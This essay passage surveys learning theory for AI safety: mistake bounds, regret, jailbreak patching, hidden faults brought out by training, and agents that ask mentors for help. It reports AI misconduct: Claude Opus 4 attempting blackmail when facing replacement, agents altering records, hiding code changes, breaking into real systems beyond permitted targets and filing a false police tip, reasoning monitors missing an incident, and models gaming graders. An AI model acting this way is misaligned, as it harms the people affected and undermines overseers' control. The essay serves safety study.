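2. The adversary shows a new string from the true language.

The generator makes a mistake if its string isn't in the true language. Nobody tells it about its mistakes, so it has to learn from valid examples alone.

Earlier work on this problem measured how soon the generator makes its last mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues count the mistakes instead, and the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose two candidate languages have exactly a million strings in common, and the adversary shows those first. The generator can safely output shared strings until none are left. It then has to choose a string that belongs to only one of the languages, and the adversary shows a string from the other. The generator makes only one mistake, in round 1,000,001.

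For a finite list of N languages, the researchers adapt the weighting method that Joshi and colleagues used for learning from correct demonstrations. The resulting generator makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, which is ten for 1,024 languages. For some lists, no generator can guarantee fewer.

Infinite lists require two changes to the method. The i-th language gets a starting weight of 1/i², so the total weight never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The generator also considers only the first 2ᵗ languages in round t, so language i comes into play after at most log₂ i rounds. If language i is the true one, each later mistake doubles its weight. After k such mistakes,

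2ᵏ/i² ≤ π²/6, so k ≤ 2 log₂ i + 0.72.

Even if the generator makes a mistake in every earlier round, it makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes in total, where i is the true language's position on the list. If the true language is the millionth on the list, the generator makes at most 60 mistakes.

This limit is finite for every language but has no maximum across the list, so no single M covers the whole list. Developers who don't know the true language's position on the list can't tell which limit applies. Making fewer mistakes can also mean making the last one later. For some lists, a generator that matches the best previous guarantee on when the last mistake occurs must make at least i − 1 mistakes on language i. For the thousandth language, that is at least 999 mistakes instead of at most 30.

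If n of the adversary's strings don't belong to the true language, a generator with N candidate languages can still keep its mistakes to at most 2(n + log₂ N). With 1,024 candidates and 50 such strings, the limit is 120 mistakes, so a few wrong corrections need not make the number of mistakes unlimited.

Unlike this generator, a chat assistant has to answer the questions people ask. The theory can allow for that, because Joshi and colleagues' setting gives each question its own correct answers, and the researchers also extend that setting to infinite lists. Computation is a bigger obstacle, since by round 60 the generator would have to consider more than a billion billion languages. The theorem shows that a learner with few mistakes exists, but it doesn't give a mistake bound for the fine-tuning that developers use.

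### A limit that is hard to compute

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that people may be unable to find the limit even if it exists. They treat each possible response as a rule that labels a token 1 if the token is in the response and 0 if it isn't. There are finitely many safe responses, and one of them is the safest answer to a given restricted request. As the model writes, it predicts whether each candidate token belongs to that answer. So a mistake is a wrong prediction about one token, whereas each of the 200 corrections was for a whole conversation.

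The best possible mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. Manurangsi and Rubinstein showed in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor for every class, assuming the randomized exponential time hypothesis is true. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that developers can't predict how many mistakes a model will make, and that attackers can't predictably break its safety training. They call this "safety symmetry" and think it favours developers, who can still test and repair the model.

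If this hardness protects a model, developers have a reason to keep its safe responses secret. Such secrecy conflicts with proposals to let the public help decide how models should behave. Spelda and Stritecky suggest collecting people's preferences openly, then training the model on a private set of responses based on those preferences.

Their experiment consists of a few single prompts. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what we can learn from the difficulty of computing the Littlestone dimension, and chose a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe answer. GPT-4o gave a different answer, which they also judged safe. When they attached the paper, GPT-4o began its answer with the chosen sentence, as they had predicted. The same technique worked on three other models. A false hint in the prompt led GPT-4o to give an answer they considered unsafe.

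The experiment shows that extra information in a prompt can change a model's answer, but it doesn't measure a mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky take the length of the chosen sentence, 13 tokens, as the mistake bound. But the Littlestone dimension depends on the whole class of responses, not on the length of one response. To force 13 mistakes, an adversary needs a class of at least 2¹³ = 8,192 responses. If the class contained only the chosen sentence, a learner that knew the class would make no mistakes.

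M can be finite even when the Littlestone dimension is hard to compute. Any finite class C has a mistake bound of at most log₂|C|, which is easy to calculate once we know the number of responses. This may be much higher than the Littlestone dimension, but the conversions work with any valid upper limit. The higher the limit, the more data they need. The hardness result also concerns the worst case. The dimension may be very hard to compute for some classes, but a short argument was enough for the lists of forbidden features. The result depends on a hypothesis that is false if OpenAI's disproof holds.

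As with the chat assistant, developers can measure a model's failure rate on random requests without knowing M. Attackers don't need to know M either, because they may need only one prompt that works.

### One example of each kind of attack

Researchers can also measure how well a patch works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from models trained to refuse them. They used three language models, each protected by a filter that checks prompts before the model answers.

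The researchers gave the filter one successful jailbreak of each of the six kinds. Another language model then generated about 1,000 similar prompts per kind, and the researchers fine-tuned the filter on these together with harmless prompts. The success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for fresh jailbreaks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for new variants of those kinds. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

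One correction can therefore prevent many later failures, which gives some reason to hope that M is small. If there were K kinds of jailbreak and one correction fully dealt with each kind, the filter would need at most K corrections. But some attacks of every kind might still work after a correction, and nobody has a complete list of kinds. Peng and colleagues tested new variants of the six kinds but no new kind. They also added examples only from those six, so their results don't show whether a patch for a seventh kind would undo earlier patches.

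Anthropic, which develops Claude, has reported progress on a different kind of failure. In 2025, it tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. The model attempted blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now says it has completely removed this behaviour from newer models. But in follow-up work, Anthropic described four other failure modes, with examples in which AI agents altered records or hid a code change. The original tests, on which the fix worked, didn't cover every way an agent can act against its instructions.

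In another case, later models still showed the original failure. During cybersecurity exercises, several Claude models broke into real companies' systems because the exercises were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going beyond its permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

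The later models aren't patched copies of Mythos 5, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a particular correction. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments may explain part of the improvement. The later models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so their rate of harmful actions on real systems may be different.

None of these results gives an upper limit on M, and a longer record of patches wouldn't either. If developers have corrected 500 failures with the same update procedure, they know that its M is at least 500, but they can't conclude from the record that the 501st correction will be the last.

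### Correct examples that bring out a fault

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that correct examples can bring out a fault that previously had little effect. Developers generally expect such examples to help a model, or at least do no harm.

In one experiment, researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps didn't have this effect.

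Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model could associate German with either the name Michael or the number task, because the two always appear together in the 5,000 lists. They think the task is more prominent, so training links German mainly to the task and the effect doesn't show up in ordinary conversations. The normal lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

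They express this in a simple regression model. Let n_p be the number of faulty examples and n_c the number of correct ones, and let q measure how closely the two kinds match, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The share of the unwanted behaviour that appears when a prompt contains the name is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)),

where a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is about 3% for 5,000 faulty examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching correct examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

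They found a similar effect in a small image classifier. The faulty data included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and wrongly labelled as 7. After training on this data, the classifier read 9.8% of marked pictures of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this share to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

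A further experiment used examples in which a model games its grading criteria instead of doing the task properly, each with an instruction that made passing the grading script the only goal. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked with that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's own answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to only 4.5% of questions asked with the normal instruction, so a developer who tested it that way would have seen almost no change.

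These experiments show that the effect of a correct example can depend on the rest of the training data. Halving is simpler, because a correct example can only eliminate wrong rules. A proof of a mistake bound for fine-tuning would have to account for this dependence. The experiments used small models, and the damage required faulty examples with a feature that the correct ones lacked, so they don't show that a correction can damage a model whose other training data are sound.

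Some repairs also work only on some prompts. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Dubiński and others tried mixing in harmless data and further training on good answers. These methods stopped misaligned behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it returned when prompts resembled the original training data. Developers might therefore count a failure as corrected when the model can still repeat it.

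### Eighty-one days before the police found out

Developers can correct only the failures they notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent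 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the incident, and a widely used model can repeat a failure many times in that period.

Developers can also miss failures when they are looking for them. After the cybersecurity break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had left out some transcripts of models with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of these, selected by an automated scan, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

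Some kinds of failure are harder to detect than others, which is a problem for any estimate that assumes a minimum chance of noticing each kind. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the most concerning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, so the monitors didn't treat its actions as causing real harm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably in tests.

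Even when developers notice a failure, they may misunderstand its cause. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Disconnecting the exercises from the internet would prevent the same accident, but it wouldn't correct the models' biased reasoning or recklessness.

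## When a single mistake is too costly

A limit of 200 corrections counts every failure of a chat assistant equally. The assistant would stay within the limit whether it got 199 dates wrong and once gave someone working instructions for a weapon, or gave out such instructions 200 times. Likewise, if an assistant fails in one conversation in a million, those failures could all be of the most harmful kind.

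If the worst possible mistake does damage ρ, a bound of M mistakes limits the total damage to Mρ, and an error rate of ε limits the average damage per input to ερ. If ρ is enormous, both limits may still allow too much damage.

The filter with ten features shows how much the kind of mistake matters. The learner that starts with all ten features on its list only makes mistakes by refusing requests it should allow. But if halving breaks ties by allowing the request, an adversary can make halving wrongly allow ten requests in a row. If a wrongful refusal costs $1 and a wrongful approval costs $1 million, the same bound of ten mistakes limits the damage to $10 for the first learner and $10 million for halving.

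### Credit for trivial predictions

Regret guarantees have the further weakness that they compare only total scores, so successes on trivial questions can offset mistakes on important ones. Paul Christiano gives an example in *Online guarantees and AI control*. Suppose a predictor's total score on any sequence of questions is about as good as that of the best strategy a person could follow. Suppose it is also much better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each success on the detail adds a point to its score, which can offset a completely wrong answer to an important question. If it has more of these points than there are important questions, it can get all the important questions wrong and still match the human total.

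Suppose 100 out of a million predictions matter and the rest are trivial. A person who guesses the trivial ones right half the time and gets five of the important ones wrong makes 499,955 errors. A predictor that gets 60% of the trivial ones right and every important one wrong makes only 400,060.

A mistake bound prevents this kind of saving, because the true rule makes no errors and the learner can't do better than that. But a learner that makes at most M = 200 mistakes can still make all of them on the questions that matter most.

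Christiano's remedy is to compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself. One modification adds a person who consults the predictor but uses ordinary human judgment for important decisions. In the example, the person and predictor together make 399,965 errors, 95 fewer than the predictor alone. A predictor guaranteed to do almost as well as this team couldn't get all the important questions wrong.

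When fewer questions matter, the learner has to come closer to matching the best strategy. With two strategies and a million rounds, the standard randomized learner described earlier guarantees only that its expected regret is at most about 589 errors, which doesn't rule out a gap of 95 errors. The remedy requires either a much smaller regret or a score that gives important questions more weight. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying.

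### When no single decision matters much

Christiano has also tried to define when totals are good enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over long periods.

In the formal version, an AI receives inputs x[1], …, x[T] and produces one output for each. The largest loss that any single output can cause is ρ. Retraining takes time, so when the AI makes decision t + k, its developers have trained it on the data only up to decision t. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model (one that always acts as its developers intend), within

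O(ρk√T).

This total may grow with T, but the average loss per decision is on the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, the formula limits the loss to $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents each, and to $1 million over 100 million decisions, or one cent each. Over 10,000 decisions the limit is $10,000, which is the most the AI could lose anyway, so the formula is useful only when T is larger than k².

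For the chat assistant with 100 million conversations a day and a one-day delay, that point is about 270,000 years away. But the formula's penalty for delay is larger than it has to be. In Weinberger and Ordentlich's method, k + 1 copies of a learner take turns, so each copy handles only its share of the decisions. If the learner's regret grows like √T, the total regret is then on the order of ρ√(kT), and the guarantee starts to become meaningful after about a day.

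If one decision can lose everything, more time doesn't help, because ρ then equals the total value at stake and ρk√T is at least that large for every k and T.

ρ also covers more than immediate harm. Christiano measures a decision's loss by assuming the AI behaves perfectly afterwards, so ρ includes any harm that later good behaviour can't undo. If an output lets the AI corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control, the loss is huge even if nothing visibly goes wrong at the time. Whether a situation is low-stakes therefore depends partly on what the AI has access to and how quickly people can intervene.

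Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards spread every big change over thousands of days. That world could still get worse in a thousand small steps if people didn't understand what the AI was doing at each step.

### Why retraining could handle changing inputs

Christiano argues that when the stakes are low, developers don't have to anticipate difficult inputs, because they can train the model on the decisions that actually come up. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but it adapts as they retrain it, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm because no single decision matters much.

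The argument works by splitting the total loss into separate decisions. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of the outcome if the AI outputs y in round t and is aligned in every later round. Let y[t] be its actual output and y\*[t] the aligned one. Then

U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1]),

because both sides describe the same course of events, in which the AI gives its actual output in round t and aligned outputs from then on. The total loss is the difference between being aligned from the start and what really happened. With k = 1, the intermediate values cancel, which gives

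U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σₜ (U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t])).

Each term on the right compares two outputs for an input that occurred, so the sum is the regret of an online learner. Regret bounds can hold for any sequence of inputs, so the argument doesn't need a fixed distribution.

The weak point of this argument is the bound on the learner's regret. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss on some examples. Its regret is at most on the order of ρ√T if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. With such a loss, whenever the current parameters do worse than the best ones, a small enough step downhill brings them closer to the best ones. That distance can only shrink so far, which limits the regret. The loss of a neural network can have many separate valleys, so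 a step downhill may lead away from the best parameters, and the proof fails.

Christiano acknowledges this but expects a similar bound to hold in practice. If gradient descent can't find the best parameters, unaligned models are held back as well as aligned ones, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find. This argument is heuristic, and Christiano was prepared to revise it if experiments suggested otherwise. Clarke and colleagues found that adding correct examples can bring out a hidden fault, which is one reason for caution.

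The argument also assumes that developers can score every output correctly, accounting for effects that take years to appear. Christiano considers finding a good enough score the main difficulty.

### Asking before acting

Retraining comes after a mistake, so it can't help if the first mistake is disastrous. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask for help before it acts. In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The mentor might be a doctor supervising an AI doctor, or a human driver who can take over from a robotic car.

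Let μₜ(x, y) be the chance that the agent avoids catastrophe in round t if it takes action y on input x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances over all T rounds. If the chance is 99.9% in each round, the product is about 37% over 1,000 rounds and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 rounds, even though the average stays at 99.9%.

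The researchers measure the agent against the mentor. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, the regret is

log Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − log Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the regret is 0.01, the agent avoids it with probability of about 98%.

Online learning theory usually requires only that the average regret per round approach zero. Here the total regret must approach zero. An agent with a 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each round would meet the usual requirement, but over 10,000 rounds its risk would be 1% per round, making a catastrophe almost certain. The total is smaller for runs that are longer from the start, because the agent knows T in advance and is more cautious when T is larger. It doesn't fall as a run goes on.

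The agent never observes the chances μₜ, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to inputs it hasn't asked about.

Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. If a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe too. Formally, there is a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

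|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, this assumption fails when distance is measured by size alone. A better measure would place the two spots far apart. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent could never safely make even one mistake.

### Too few questions

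Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. This holds even if the inputs are random and the mentor is perfectly safe.

The construction divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one risky action, and a coin toss decides which is which. The risk from the wrong action rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. An answer in one section gives no information about the others.

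With L = 1, a million rounds and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, where it picks the wrong action about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of getting through all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than the number of rounds. With a million sections, the agent would know even less, but each mistake would be so mild that the agent would still have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe even after a million of them.

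### Making each mistake cheap

The construction needs mentors who can follow any pattern of actions across the sections, so the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. For simpler mentors, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the share of rounds with questions approach zero if the class of possible mentor policies has finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are smoothed, so that an adversary can't concentrate them on tiny regions.

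The agent works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary online learner that proposes an action for each input. Ask the mentor in a small random share of rounds, and train the learner on those answers.
2. Look through the stored inputs for the nearest one on which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If it is farther away than some distance r, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and store the input and the answer.
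4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The online learner limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits the risk added each time. The agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action on an input within distance r, so by local generalization each mistake adds at most Lr to the risk. If the learner makes R mistakes on average, the total added risk is at most LrR.

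Suppose the mentor follows one of 1,024 known policies with two possible actions, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and L = 1. Halving would make at most ten mistakes if it learned of every one. If the agent asks at random in one round in ten, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes on average, by the same calculation as for developers who notice one failure in ten. The agent must also ask about unfamiliar inputs, which takes up to about 1/r questions for each action. Over a million rounds, this gives the following limits:

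| Distance r | Added chance of catastrophe | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | about 102,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | about 120,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | about 300,000 |

An adversary can force any online learner to make unlimited mistakes on thresholds on a line, but Plaut and colleagues show that this case is also manageable with a mentor, using a different method. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer for other inputs there. After using an interval for a certain number of rounds, the agent splits it in half and asks again. An adversary can still cause many mistakes by choosing inputs near the cut-off, but the interval around the cut-off keeps shrinking, so the mistakes become less dangerous. With L = 1 and 10,000 starting intervals between 0 and 1, a million rounds take at most 50,000 questions and add at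 most 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Their work left open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against an unrestricted adversary.

### What the mentor has to provide

The agent's safety is measured against the mentor's, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is careless. For the mentor to have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds, the mentor's risk must average about one in 100 million per round. Plaut and colleagues argue that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, perhaps people should avoid the application.

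The mentor must also follow one fixed policy from a class the agent knows, but human supervisors get tired, disagree with one another and change their minds. And they must answer before the agent acts. If the chat assistant asked about 1% of its 100 million daily conversations, its mentors would have to answer a million questions a day.

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cost of asking an expert for help when classifiers are based on language models. The agent can either call an expert or guess and receive no feedback on whether the guess was right. But the paper assumes random inputs from one distribution and aims for low regret, not for avoiding a single catastrophe.

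Inputs with more coordinates require far more questions. With two coordinates instead of one, covering all inputs to within a distance of 0.001 could take over a million questions for each action, so in a million rounds the agent might never act without asking. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question. The bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of coordinates. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds for one coordinate and about four million times as many for ten.

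The follow-up's main result concerns agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, since a robot could stay safe by never moving. Trial and error won't work, because one untried action might lead to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. The follow-up compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the agent doesn't get credit for making the best of a situation it has ruined. When each round's reward is between 0 and 1, an algorithm whose regret in the catastrophe model is at most R in every environment earns a total reward over T rounds that is at most (T + 1)R below the mentor's. With R = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.01 per round.

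The researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires heavy computation and a perfect measure of how far each input is from earlier ones. Reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem, and an attacker would look for dangerous inputs that the agent mistakes for familiar ones.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting, which it does when an input looks unfamiliar. For random inputs from any fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero. A chatbot can abstain by declining to answer, but a car at full speed has no equally safe way to abstain.
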